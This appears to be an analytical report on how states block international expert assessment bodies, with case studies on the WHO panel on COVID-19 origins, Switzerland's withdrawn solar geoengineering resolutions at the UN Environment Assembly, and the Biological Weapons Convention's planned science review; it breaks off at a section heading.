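# International expert panels on contested technologies, and how states block them

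## What expert assessment bodies do and where states can block them

An assessment body is a group of experts mandated to review and summarise existing knowledge for governments, but not to make rules. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reported on climate science since 1990. Governments have also created or proposed such bodies for genetically modified crops, biological weapons, the effects of nuclear weapons, methods of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Each body has a founding text, the "terms of reference", that sets its task, scope, membership and procedures.

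Blocking means any act by a state, whatever its motive, that prevents an assessment body from being created or that narrows, delays, discredits or withholds resources from its work. Many blockers are interested states, meaning those with a military, commercial or political stake in what an assessment may find. Others object on principle, for example because they believe that studying a technology legitimizes it or that the subject is outside the forum's remit.

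### Regulators, inspectors, negotiators and researchers

A regulator makes or enforces binding rules. A national medicines agency, for example, can refuse to license a drug, while an assessment body can only report that the drug damages the liver. An inspectorate gathers evidence on site to check whether a state is keeping its commitments. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, measure nuclear material at sites that states have agreed to open to them. Assessment bodies rarely have a right to enter sites, so they read what others have published or chosen to send.

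Expert assessment bodies are most easily confused with the UN's "groups of governmental experts". Members of those groups may know the subject very well, but they speak for their governments and negotiate their text, which often includes recommendations on how states should behave. Members of an assessment body usually serve in a personal capacity, meaning that they take no instructions from a government or employer. Assessment bodies also differ from research programmes in that they weigh existing data and identify what is missing, rather than producing new data.

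Many assessment bodies also agree that their reports must be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive. A report may describe the consequences of several choices but may not recommend one. Governments find it easier to accept a body that leaves the decision to them.

### Why governments want a shared account of the facts

Suppose two states share a fish stock. One state's scientists estimate that boats can safely take 100,000 tonnes a year, while the other's estimate 60,000. If the negotiators start with both numbers, they have to argue about biology as well as shares, and a delegation that wants delay can prolong the scientific dispute for years. If a joint panel has already settled on 75,000 tonnes with a stated margin of error, the negotiators only have to agree on how to divide the catch.

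Smaller states also need a common assessment because few of them can pay for their own research on a new technology. Without one, they depend on what the leading powers or the companies choose to tell them. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be believed. In his view, institutions that fail to balance these needs lose their authority.

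For the same reason, a state might prefer to have no assessment at all. Uncertainty is sometimes useful in negotiations, and a government that expects an unwelcome finding gives up negotiating options once it agrees to a common account.

### Credibility, legitimacy and relevance

The usual vocabulary for judging these bodies comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues, who asked why decision-makers so often lack the information they need while scientists produce information that nobody uses. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), they looked at water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and North Atlantic fisheries. With two further authors, they then published the framework in a scientific journal as *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). That article drew on more than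 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on crisis communication.

Cash and colleagues explain their three qualities by starting with one scientist advising one decision-maker. The scientist has to know which questions the decision-maker faces, or the advice will be useless however sound it is. They call this kind of relevance salience. A farmer, for example, needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall. If a second scientist gives conflicting advice, the decision-maker must choose whom to believe. This is a matter of credibility, which means whether the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Adding a second decision-maker with other interests raises questions about who chose the experts, who framed the problem, and whose concerns they left out. These are questions of legitimacy, the belief that the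 process was unbiased and fair.

Different audiences judge an assessment's relevance, credibility and legitimacy differently. Most users cannot check the science themselves, so they judge credibility by the procedure, the names on the list or the organisation's record. An assessment must also meet a minimum standard on all three qualities at once, and with several audiences. It can fail on just one of these. The parties to the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it answered questions that held little interest for them. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries began to question the process because it included so few scientists from their part of the world.

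Such a body is hard to design because a step that raises one quality can lower another. If governments help to set the questions, the answers are more likely to be relevant, but politicians may appear to have shaped the science. Separating the scientists from governments protects credibility but reduces relevance, because nobody on the panel knows what ministers have to decide. Excluding sceptics and experts with minority views may also protect credibility, but those left out will call the process unfair.

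The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, divide the work between governments and experts. Oweke explains that governments help to define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries, while experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence. Each body is governed by a plenary, a meeting of all its member states. Under line-by-line approval, government delegates agree on each sentence of a summary before publication. Working this way takes time. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, an IPCC cycle takes six to seven years and an IPBES assessment takes three.

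The framework has a weakness as an explanation of why assessments fail. Cash and colleagues claim that the minimum levels exist but don't claim to know where they are, and they add that the levels vary by issue and over time. Someone looking back at a failed assessment can therefore nearly always find a quality that was too low. The framework works better as a guide to where an opponent will attack. Cash and colleagues note that actors who dislike an assessment's implications play up uncertainty and disagreement among scientists to damage its credibility. A state can also attack an assessment's legitimacy by complaining about who chose the experts.

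### One objector among 193 states

A single state's power to block a decision depends heavily on how decisions are made. Under the consensus rule, one formal objection stops a proposal, but a state that dislikes the proposal can let it through by staying silent. In a recorded vote, the majority decides and the minutes list each state's position. Under a third method, an official such as the head of a UN agency appoints the experts using powers that states granted earlier, and states do not vote on the members.

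The United Nations has 193 member states. Suppose that 192 of them want an assessment body and one does not.

| Rule | Result | What it takes to stop the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus rule | Fails | 1 formal objection |
| Recorded vote, simple majority | Passes, 192 to 1 | 97 votes against, if all 193 vote |
| Recorded vote, two-thirds majority | Passes, 192 to 1 | 65 votes against, if all 193 vote |
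| Appointment by an official | Goes ahead | No fixed number; opponents must persuade the official or change the mandate |

Abstentions lower the number of votes needed for a majority. The UN General Assembly counts only members "present and voting", so if 100 of the 193 member states abstain, 47 of the remaining 93 votes make a simple majority.

Under the consensus rule, a state seldom has to use its power to block a text. Delegates tend to remove any sentence they know one government will refuse, so the text is weakened rather than rejected. A recorded vote takes away that leverage and shows who objected, but it also lets the losing side say that it never agreed to the body and owes it nothing.

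There are still serious arguments for consensus, particularly on weapons. A decision that the main military powers have voted against may change nothing, and some of them would not join a forum in which a majority could bind them. Appointment by an official is quick and hard to veto, but the official's authority comes from states, which also approve the budget and elect the official's successor.

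### Seven points at which a state can block

An assessment passes through several stages, and a state that loses at one can try again at the next. The list below puts these stages in a convenient order for comparing cases. The list is original to this report.

1. Creation. The state votes against the founding decision, objects under the consensus rule, or bargains until the sponsors withdraw the proposal.
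2. Scope. It accepts the body but cuts the awkward question out of the terms of reference.
3. Choice of members. It vetoes names, insists on its own nominees or discourages its scientists from serving.
4. Access to evidence. It holds data, sites, samples or witnesses that the experts need, and does not provide them.
5. Approval of the text. Where governments must agree the wording, its delegates weaken or delete findings.
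6. Money. It withholds contributions or votes down the budget, so that the body meets less often or loses its staff.
7. Use of the finished report. It disputes the findings, or keeps other institutions from welcoming, citing or acting on them.

The decision rule matters most for the first three points and the fifth. It matters much less for evidence, because a state that holds the only copy of a record can withhold it without a vote.

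### Access to evidence: the search for the origin of COVID-19

In May 2020 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a resolution calling for a search for the source of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. WHO and China agreed terms of reference for a joint mission that July. International and Chinese experts worked together in China in early 2021, but their March report did not identify the virus's origin. SBS's *WHO seeks experts for pandemic prevention group* reports that when WHO then proposed a second stage with audits of laboratories in Wuhan, the city of the first known cases, China reacted angrily and rejected a request for raw data on the earliest patients as political.

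WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, took another route in 2021 and appointed a standing panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). WHO selected 26 experts from more than 700 applicants, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*, and put the names out for a two-week public consultation. The newspaper reported that WHO then reopened applications for three days to attract more specialists in fields such as ethics, social science and biosafety. The members served in a personal capacity, though some held government posts, including an assistant deputy health minister in Saudi Arabia. Maria Van Kerkhove, WHO's technical lead on COVID-19, stressed at the time that the group would evaluate existing evidence and would not organise missions to China or anywhere else.

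SAGO met 52 times, examined four hypotheses and published its findings on 27 June 2025 in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*. It concluded that most of the available evidence supports a natural spillover from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species. Some of the strongest evidence came from swabs taken at the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, where some stalls yielded both the virus and the DNA of animals susceptible to it. SAGO could not establish that the first infection happened there, since the market may only have amplified an outbreak that began elsewhere. It found no new support for the idea that the virus arrived on imported frozen goods, and no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural evolution.

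The remaining hypothesis was an accident, either in a laboratory or during field research. Here SAGO reported that it could not make an assessment. Nobody had presented evidence for such an accident beyond speculation, but the group had not seen the records that would allow it to rule one out. The requests that China had not met covered three kinds of information:

- more than 500 genetic sequences of the virus from patients early in the pandemic;
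- details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, including the farms that supplied them and how investigators had sampled and tested them;
- the research and safety practices of laboratories in Wuhan, with the health records of their staff.

In a press release on the same day, WHO (2025) stated that China had shared this information neither with SAGO nor with WHO.

Besides their requests to China, WHO and SAGO had asked Germany and the United States for information, including data behind government reports, and had not received everything they needed. Health Policy Watch reported that the group lacked key American and German intelligence reports. China had met some requests. Several Chinese institutions briefed the panel, and Chinese scientists had tested 43,850 stored blood samples from Wuhan, as the 2021 mission had recommended, and reported no antibodies to the virus. But SAGO had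 no original raw data from any source and worked mainly from published papers.

The China National Health Commission (2025) answered three days later. It pointed out that SAGO had found no new evidence and had reached no conclusion contrary to the 2021 joint study. It blamed "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals" for what it called false information and groundless demands in the report, and said China had shared its data "without reservation". China had long held this position. After SAGO's preliminary report in June 2022, CGTN (2022), the Chinese state broadcaster, quoted a foreign ministry spokesman who supported science-based research into the origins, opposed its political manipulation, and said China had twice received WHO's experts.

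These accounts are hard to reconcile fully. Some of the records may not exist; SAGO itself acknowledged that evidence on a laboratory origin was either unavailable or withheld. But this cannot explain every item on the list, because SAGO and WHO said they knew more data existed and gave the sequences as an example. If they were right, China's conduct meets the definition of blocking whatever the reason for it, and so does that of the other two governments to the extent that they withheld what the panel needed. The missing records left one hypothesis untested but did not push SAGO towards a wrong answer, and Tedros responded that all hypotheses "must remain on the table". This outcome also harms a government with nothing to hide, because it remains under suspicion.

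China's preference for the 2021 study over SAGO's fits the framework of Cash and colleagues fairly well. China had helped to write the terms of the joint mission and Chinese scientists made up half of the team, so the process looked legitimate to Beijing. SAGO's distance from governments was meant to make it credible elsewhere, but Beijing attacked it as a tool of other countries. Four of SAGO's 27 members asked WHO not to list them as authors on its report: Yungui Yang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Vladimir Dedkov of Russia's Pasteur Institute, Sowath Ly of the Institut Pasteur du Cambodge, and Carlos Morel, who resigned two weeks before publication. The report does not give their reasons.

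Appointment by an official thus protected SAGO at several of the seven points. No government could veto its creation, vote a name off its list or edit its conclusions. But its mandate did not oblige states to hand over any files. The group has continued its work without the power to demand them. María Dolores Fernández García of Spain's national microbiology centre joined it in August 2026, according to Europa Press' *Una investigadora del ISCIII se incorpora al grupo asesor de la OMS* (2026).

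## Solar geoengineering: two proposals withdrawn at the UN Environment Assembly

WHO's Director-General could appoint SAGO without a vote by governments, but Switzerland needed other governments to agree when it asked the UN Environment Assembly to commission an assessment of solar geoengineering. It withdrew one proposal in March 2019 and another in February 2024 because they could not agree. The Assembly, which meets in Nairobi, is open to all UN members and guides the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). It tries to decide by consensus, so sponsors tend to withdraw a text that remains in dispute.

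### Why opponents object even to research

Solar geoengineering, which diplomats call solar radiation modification (SRM), would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the best-known version, operators would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather. This would lower temperatures but not remove the greenhouse gases that cause warming. Ross, in *Safety fears stall U.N. bid to examine sun-blocking climate change tech*, reported critics' fears that SRM could disrupt weather and farming, especially in poorer countries. But Legal Planet's *Governing Geoengineering at the United Nations* (2019) reported that one modelling team had just found that moderate use might reduce climate change almost everywhere without leaving any region climatically worse off.

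Opponents of SRM research believe that studying the technology, unlike studying asteroid impacts, makes the danger more likely. If politicians expect a cheap way to cool the planet, they may cut emissions more slowly, a problem known as moral hazard. Research also creates equipment, careers and institutions that are hard to close down later. Opponents expect a few powerful states to control the technology, although its effects would reach everyone.

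Governments had already agreed to some restraints in 2010, when the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted what many diplomats and scholars call a de facto moratorium on geoengineering. It isn't binding, and the United States has not ratified the convention. *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* (McLaren and Corry, 2024) describes the rules in this field as patchy.

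### The proposal of 2019

Switzerland denied that it wanted to promote geoengineering. In a concept note quoted in C2G2's *Preparing for UNEA-4* (2019), its government wrote that it wanted countries to understand the technology's implications and to prevent any country from using it alone. In a commentary for the Salata Institute's *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution*, Ina Möller of Lund University explained that the Swiss environment agency based its climate policy on cutting emissions, but also believed that the precautionary principle favoured keeping a wide range of options open. That principle holds that governments should guard against serious harm before the evidence is complete. Other delegations in Nairobi cited it as a reason to hold geoengineering back.

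Chatterjee's *Solar Radiation Modification resolution withdrawn at UNEA-6* (2024) listed ten countries that joined Switzerland as sponsors: Burkina Faso, Georgia, Liechtenstein, Mali, Mexico, Micronesia, Montenegro, Niger, Senegal and South Korea. Geoengineering Monitor's *Why is geoengineering being discussed at UNEA* (2019) also listed Monaco and New Zealand. Möller saw the choice of comparatively neutral countries, many of them in the Global South, as an effort to give the proposal legitimacy. She thought the Assembly was a diplomatically safe forum because it had less power and fewer fixed positions than the climate and biodiversity conventions.

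The Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment's *Geoengineering on the Agenda at the United Nations Environment Assembly* quoted the central request, that UNEP "prepare an assessment of the status of geoengineering technologies". The technologies included SRM and carbon dioxide removal (taking the gas out of the air). UNEP would examine the science of each technology and possible ways of governing it. An independent expert group would advise UNEP's Executive Director, and the assessment would be due by August 2020, according to ETC Group's *High-Emitting, Oil-Producing Countries Block Progress on Geoengineering Governance at United Nations* (2019).

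Delegates began work on the text on Monday 4 March. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 March 2019* (2019) says that some delegates objected because the IPCC was already considering the subject and there was no agreement on which technologies counted as geoengineering. Supporters answered that information was urgently needed and that UNEP was well placed to oversee the work. By Tuesday, two countries had withheld their agreement from the entire text. On Sunday 10 March, the sponsors returned with a shorter draft that asked for a report instead of an assessment.

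Olaf Corry, an international relations scholar who followed the talks in Nairobi, wrote in the Salata Institute collection that the sponsors made further concessions. They reduced the study to a "compilation", deleted a line about the lack of multilateral control and oversight, and added a warning against duplicating work. They also named the IPCC first as the "main" and then as "the primary" forum for assessment. Opponents still put the whole text in square brackets, which mark wording that at least one delegation does not accept, and argued that it was too early. Switzerland withdrew the draft on Wednesday 13 March.

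### What the opponents of 2019 wanted

Most accounts name the United States and Saudi Arabia as the leading opponents. Both said they preferred to leave the matter to the IPCC. Jesse Reynolds, a legal scholar, thought this was a reasonable position on the science, since the IPCC's mandate covers possible responses to climate change. But the IPCC has no mandate to regulate a technology, and the plan for its next report mentioned geoengineering in only eight of several hundred bullet points, by Corry's count. The political scientist Sikina Jinnah pointed out that the United States had refused to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5 degrees of warming at a 2018 climate conference. Its new support for the IPCC therefore looked tactical to several observers.

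Some delegates gave *The Economist* a different explanation, which Legal Planet quoted. They thought the Americans did not even want to discuss a framework that might limit what they could do later. Saudi Arabia objected openly that treating carbon removal and SRM together could lead to undue restrictions. Corry noted that the two most strident objectors were big fossil fuel producers, but left open whether this was a coincidence.

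Reynolds doubted that such countries were protecting geoengineering. He thought governments that resist climate action were unlikely to champion geoengineering, because they would have to admit how serious the problem is. He reported that American and Saudi resistance was strongest where the draft recognised the severity of climate change and referred to the IPCC's latest report.

Two eyewitnesses disagree about who refused the final compromise. Duncan McLaren, an environmental researcher, wrote in the Salata Institute collection that the United States and Saudi Arabia rejected every effort to find one. Matthias Honegger, a climate policy researcher, remembered the last day differently. By then Switzerland had removed the European Union's reference to the precautionary principle and was proposing only a report on how international organisations saw their own roles in governing the technologies.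 Honegger thought the United States appeared ready to accept this version but the EU did not. There was no recorded vote, so neither account can be checked against an official list of positions.

Reynolds also blamed Bolivia and some European countries for adding language on precaution that the United States was certain to reject, and suspected that campaign groups had influenced them. McLaren replied that Reynolds overestimated the campaigners' influence, since many governments had serious doubts of their own. *Clash of Geofutures and the Remaking of Planetary Order* (McLaren and Corry, 2021) later drew on evidence from delegates, activists and climate modellers to describe geoengineering as subject to clashing interests, knowledge traditions and geopolitics.

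The concessions suggest that the United States and Saudi Arabia were in large part resisting restraint. A complaint about duplication explains why they wanted the IPCC to do the work, but not why the sponsors had to remove the line on missing oversight, or why they also removed a warning against treating geoengineering as an alternative to cutting emissions. However, the two governments may have feared restraint on carbon removal more than on SRM. Honegger described the United States as perhaps the leading country in rewarding carbon removal at the time, and Saudi Arabia's complaint was also about carbon removal.

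### The proposal of 2024

For its second attempt, Switzerland left out carbon removal, as several commentators had advised in 2019. Its first partners were Guinea, Monaco and Senegal. Biermann recounts in *African Countries Call for Non-Use of Solar Geoengineering in UN Environment Assembly* that Senegal withdrew its support early on and Guinea followed. The departures were a bad sign, particularly since Senegal had also sponsored the 2019 text. Georgia and Israel signed on as co-sponsors. UNEP's *Proposed clustering for draft resolutions and decisions* still lists Guinea among the countries that submitted the draft.

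Switzerland proposed a scientific expert group and a UNEP report to inform its discussions. The report would define SRM technologies, describe the state of the science, and identify who was developing or using them. It would also set out their risks and benefits, examine ethical problems such as moral hazard, and recommend further work. The 2019 plan had included an assessment of possible ways to govern each technology, but the new proposal did not.

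Many more countries took part than in 2019. The African Group negotiated as a bloc, led by Djibouti, which said that SRM posed "severe and maybe even existential risks to Africa and to the world". The group wanted the text to mention an August 2023 decision by African environment ministers that called for a global mechanism for the non-use of SRM. It argued that the technology shifted responsibility away from the people who had caused climate change, and that politicians would treat it as a "silver bullet". Colombia, Fiji, Mexico, Pakistan and Vanuatu supported much of the African position. Pakistan asked to change "potential risks" to "unacceptable risks".

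Mexico complained because Make Sunsets, an American start-up, had released balloons filled with reflective particles over Baja California without permission from the government or local communities. Mexico called this "an issue of sovereignty" and wanted the Assembly to condemn such experiments.

Biermann and Gupta identify three leading coalitions in *A paradigm shift*. The table draws on their account and Chatterjee's report of the negotiations to show how the coalitions differed.

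| Issue | United States and Saudi Arabia | European Union | African Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks or benefits | Study both | Concentrate on risks | Study risks only |
| Breadth of the work | Physical science | Also governance, ethics, human rights and security | Also social, legal, ethical and geopolitical effects |
| Host | World Climate Research Programme | UNEP, working with other bodies | UNEP |
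| Precaution | The US accepted a "precautionary approach"; Saudi Arabia opposed the principle | Include the principle | Include the principle |

Much of the argument was about the World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates climate research and is linked to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The programme had recently begun a project on "climate intervention". The United States said at first that the programme was the right place for the work and that it would not support an expert group under UNEP. Later it accepted that UNEP might collaborate with the programme. The EU expected the programme's scientists to look mostly at the benefits of SRM. According to Biermann and Gupta, some delegations were also alarmed that a leading SRM researcher co-chaired the project.

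Other governments did not fit neatly into the three coalitions. Japan, India and Canada wanted to study benefits as well as risks, and supporters of this approach argued that studying risks alone would prejudge the result. India also wanted any group to report to the science body of the UN climate convention. China shared the American concern about duplication. Indonesia, Russia and Cuba preferred an intergovernmental platform to a group of experts.

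The sponsors retreated again. Ross reported that the text went through six revisions in two weeks, which removed the expert group. The last version, drafted by the co-chairs, asked UNEP only for a paper on options for a repository of existing information about SRM. Governments and other interested groups would have been able to submit material.

In *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN* (Legal Planet), McLaren and Corry, who had returned to watch, explain why even this failed. The African delegates could not accept a role for the WMO and worried that a reference to SRM "activities" would seem to approve new ones. The Americans did not want UNEP to collect submissions from governments and campaigners before neutral scientific information was available. The United States found the opening paragraphs on precaution too strong, while the African Group, Mexico,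 Pakistan and the Pacific islands found them too weak. Switzerland withdrew the text on 29 February, the day before the session closed.

### Two kinds of opposition

The United States and Saudi Arabia wanted to keep the technology free of restraint in both years. They resisted talk of oversight in 2019 and references to moratoria and non-use in 2024. The African Group and its allies added a second kind of opposition in 2024, because they feared that an assessment would make the technology respectable. A change that satisfied one side therefore usually lost the sponsors support on the other. For instance, adding the word "benefits" brought the text closer to the American position and further from the African one.

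The African Group opposed the Swiss proposal for an expert group but favoured a repository, though not on the terms in the final draft, so it is also misleading to call it simply a blocker. The Center for International Environmental Law, which campaigns against SRM, told Reuters that African nations opposed the resolution. Hassan, who observed the talks, wrote in *A Controversial SRM Resolution Was Withdrawn at UNEA-6* (2024) that the group did not oppose adopting a resolution and had itself proposed the text on a repository. She attributed the collapse to a lack of time and capacity to form positions, made worse by lobbying outside the room. The two accounts are compatible if the proposals are considered separately.

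ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, moved in the same direction as the African states. In 2019 it was "frustrated" that the Assembly had failed to pass the Swiss resolution and blamed high-emitting oil producers. In 2024 it celebrated the failure of the second resolution. It called for a ban on geoengineering both times, but it saw the 2019 proposal as a possible step towards stricter rules, whereas in 2024 it expected advocates of the technology to dominate the expert group.

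Aarti Gupta had made a similar distinction in the Salata Institute collection. She defended the 2019 proposal because its purpose was precautionary and the work would be done within the UN, which she considered the only legitimate forum for such a political question. She doubted that the IPCC or any other venue could keep politics out, and predicted that people would call an assessment scientific or politicised depending on whether they liked its message.

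### Does assessing a technology legitimise it?

ETC Group's *A solar geoengineering Trojan horse at UNEA-6* (2024) gives the fullest version of the objection. ETC Group argues that an expert group may look neutral, but it would have to rely on the programmes that produce information on SRM, most of which are led by people who favour it. These researchers would then become the main reference in global discussions. If their task includes assessing benefits, ETC Group expects the next request to be for research on how to obtain them, which it regards as a step towards deployment.

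ETC Group also objects to the comparison that such a study would make. Some high-emitting countries wanted to weigh the risks of SRM only against those of climate change. That comparison can make a dangerous technology look attractive because the alternative is so bad, and it would leave out effects on food, indigenous rights and the balance of power between states.

Biermann and Gupta are more concerned with power than with the conduct of any particular panel. They say that a few scientists in the Global North are promoting SRM with money from philanthropic foundations, often in the name of poorer countries. After the African Group's stand, they argue, researchers can no longer treat their work as academic curiosity or easily claim that it serves the Global South. They would prefer a political forum, and mention the UN General Assembly, where developing countries have a majority of votes.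 They object to assessment by a narrow group of climate scientists, which does not rule out a broader collection of knowledge under governments' control.

Some 2024 reporting supports the worry that people will mistake study for approval. *Solar geoengineering rejected at 6th UN Environment Assembly* (Njagi, 2024) first described the Swiss text as a resolution "pushing for the adoption" of SRM, and only afterwards explained that it would have created an expert group to assess the technology.

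The claim that assessment leads to deployment is harder to support. In 2007, scientific advisers to the treaties on dumping at sea issued a statement of concern about ocean fertilisation, the adding of nutrients to the sea so that plankton absorb more carbon dioxide. Governments prohibited it the following year except for legitimate research, and in 2013 adopted an amendment to give the ban legal force. ETC Group often cites this ban with approval, and its *Briefing for UNEA6 delegates on Solar Radiation Modification* used earlier expert work of this kind to question the need for another panel. But the same history shows that expert review can lead to restraint, at least when the experts report to a body with the power to regulate.

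Supporters of an assessment reply that a lack of knowledge will not stop others from acting. Hassan mainly cites private companies, including Make Sunsets and Stardust Solutions, an Israeli start-up that was reportedly testing a system for dispersing reflective particles without disclosing what they were made of. The biodiversity convention's moratorium had not stopped such firms from developing commercial activities. She argues that countries opposed to SRM need effective ways to shape decisions about it.

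Switzerland said in its closing statement that all states should have access to information on SRM, but that access was limited, "in particular for developing countries". The United States could manage without a UN assessment because its National Academies had published two reports on climate intervention in 2015 and had appointed a committee on solar geoengineering research a few weeks before the 2019 session. Honegger thought the Swiss proposal would most benefit countries that had not built up their own expertise.

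Hassan and Thompson (2025), in *UNEA-7 and the Quiet Conversation on SRM*, summarise what they heard from civil society and youth groups in Nairobi as "ignorance is not protection; it is vulnerability". They distinguish between refusing to use a technology and refusing to learn about it. They also concede that research is not neutral, because it builds institutions and expert communities that influence later choices. They draw on conversations at one meeting and work for an organisation that promotes wider deliberation on SRM, so their account is weak evidence of how common this view is.

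The reply is strongest against people who want no assessment at all, which was not the African Group's position. The group wanted information that all states could use, and it distrusted those likely to select and interpret it. A repository would have met part of that concern, since it would not have given any panel the authority to pronounce on SRM. But each government would have had to judge the material itself, which would have been hardest for those with few specialists. A broader panel with balanced regional membership might have served them better. The African Group had suggested a "scientific consultative group" of this kind, but the United States and India opposed its request for work on political, legal and security questions.

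### Reviews without the Assembly's mandate

After the 2019 proposal failed, UNEP bypassed the consensus rule, as WHO did when it appointed SAGO, by convening an independent panel from several disciplines. The panel published *One Atmosphere* in 2023. According to Hassan, the report identified important gaps in SRM research, stressed the need for governance to guide research and decisions, and called for inclusive discussions.

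McLaren and Corry wrote on Legal Planet that taking this route meant losing the broader legitimacy a resolution would have given. *One Atmosphere* did not become the common account the Swiss had wanted. A year after it appeared, most of the states in the 2024 talks still said they did not know enough about SRM, especially its risks. This may be because small delegations have little time to read about any one subject. Some states also wanted more than a scientific summary, and a review they had not commissioned could not answer their questions about who should control the technology.

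Other institutions produced their own reviews. The UN Human Rights Council had a draft report on how new climate technologies might affect human rights, and UNESCO's ethics commission published a report on climate engineering. *Geoengineering* (Lazard, Bissett and Dyke, 2025), published by the think tank Carnegie Europe, warned that these methods risk creating new ecological and security threats and undermining more urgent changes. Assessment therefore continued after the resolutions failed, but it was divided among bodies with different mandates, none of which reported to the Assembly on the questions its members had raised.

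No government submitted a draft on SRM when the Assembly met again in December 2025. DSG, where Hassan and Thompson work, had advised delegates to use the session for expert dialogue and training instead of negotiating a formal outcome. Discussion continued in side events and corridors.

By then even UNEP's established assessments were in difficulty. At the same session, UNEP launched the seventh edition of its main report on the state of the environment, the *Global Environment Outlook*. Governments had failed to adopt the summary for policymakers, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) records that delegates agreed to leave the report out of their decision on UNEP's strategy for 2026 to 2029. In the ministerial declaration, however, they welcomed the report's launch. Hassan and Thompson report that many participants saw the dispute as a political attack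 on science by a few powerful states. Hassan and Thompson expect any future negotiation on SRM to face the same pressures.

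## Biological weapons: a science review stopped under the consensus rule

Switzerland's geoengineering proposals failed because governments could not agree on what to study or who should study it. On biological weapons, governments had already decided in 2022 to develop a scientific review. Two years later they had a detailed design that most delegations supported, but Russia's objection ended the talks.

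### A ban without a scientific body

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological and toxin weapons. It was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It had 189 members by August 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Richard Guthrie writes this series of reports for a network of non-governmental organisations. Much of the public record of the members' talks comes from him, because governments did a lot of the bargaining in private.

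A laboratory may keep a dangerous bacterium to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon, and the amount it keeps has to fit the permitted purpose. Because the ban depends on purpose, it also covers pathogens that nobody has yet discovered (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). But governments can apply such a broad rule only if they know what biologists can do.

The convention has no international organisation to run it and no system for checking that members comply. A small Implementation Support Unit organises meetings and helps states with their reports. Governments spent years negotiating a verification protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001 (Littlewood and Lentzos, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2024).

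Every five years, members hold a Review Conference, which under Article XII must take new scientific and technological developments into account. Many governments came to think that a brief discussion at each conference was not enough. CBW Events' *Opening of WG6 and setting the scene for discussion of S&T developments* (2025) gives the example of CRISPR, a tool for editing genes precisely. Governments need to know that CRISPR exists, but they also need someone to assess what it means for efforts to prevent hostile use, and opinions on that have changed since it left the experimental stage. Biological techniques have also spread through many industries, so more people now have materials and knowledge that could serve peaceful or hostile purposes. In August 2026 the chair of the talks cited recent reports that scientists had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen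 in nature.

### What governments agreed in 2022

Delegates to the Ninth Review Conference considered fairly detailed proposals for a science review. During the final week, the drafters kept removing details in the hope of reaching consensus. The conference decided only "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism that would assess scientific developments and advise members. The decision left out the mechanism's size, membership, budget and reporting.

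The conference passed these questions to a Working Group open to all members, with 60 days of meetings between 2023 and 2026. The group had to work by consensus on seven topics, including verification, scientific developments, and help for states that suffer a biological attack.

Two parts of the group's instructions, reprinted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), later came into conflict. Paragraph 16 required the group to adopt a report by consensus "at the completion of its work", for members to consider at the next Review Conference, or at an earlier special conference if they asked for one. Paragraphs 18 and 19, in separate sections, instructed the group to make "appropriate recommendations" on two new mechanisms, one for international cooperation and one for science. These paragraphs set no deadline, and the drafters had obtained agreement partly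 by leaving open whether the recommendations could go ahead before the main report.

### Why the science mechanism came with a cooperation mechanism

The cooperation mechanism would help members use biology for peaceful purposes, as Article X of the convention promises. Littlewood and Lentzos write that, under the plans delegates were discussing in mid-2024, a steering group of up to 21 states would oversee the programme, governments would contribute voluntarily to a trust fund, and most states that asked for help would pay 15 percent of a project's cost. Littlewood and Lentzos thought the two mechanisms could support each other. For example, the science body might identify a promising technology, and the fund might then pay for a trial.

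Linking scientific advice to cooperation gains supporters. A government with few biologists may see little use in a panel of experts and may fear that the panel's warnings will lead to tighter export controls. It has more reason to agree to the panel if the same decision brings training and equipment. Richer governments that want the advice have a reason to pay for the cooperation.

Under the consensus rule, linking the science panel to the cooperation fund also gives states more parts of an agreement that they can block to get what they want elsewhere. Suppose that five states object to the panel and ten others object to the fund. The panel's sponsors would have to satisfy five governments if the proposals were separate, but fifteen if they were linked, unless some of these accepted the part they disliked to get the other.

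By December 2024 delegates considered the science plan the more mature of the two, according to CBW Events' *Discussion of the S&T mechanism and ongoing bilateral consultations* (2024). Because the plans were linked, the one closer to completion had to wait for the other. Iran wanted a still larger package, and on 10 December its delegation insisted that the group settle every topic together, because "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed." Iran's position made the science mechanism depend on verification, which had divided members for more than twenty years. Such a position makes sense for a state that cares most about one topic, because it loses bargaining power once the others have obtained what they wanted.

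### 12 and 13 December 2024

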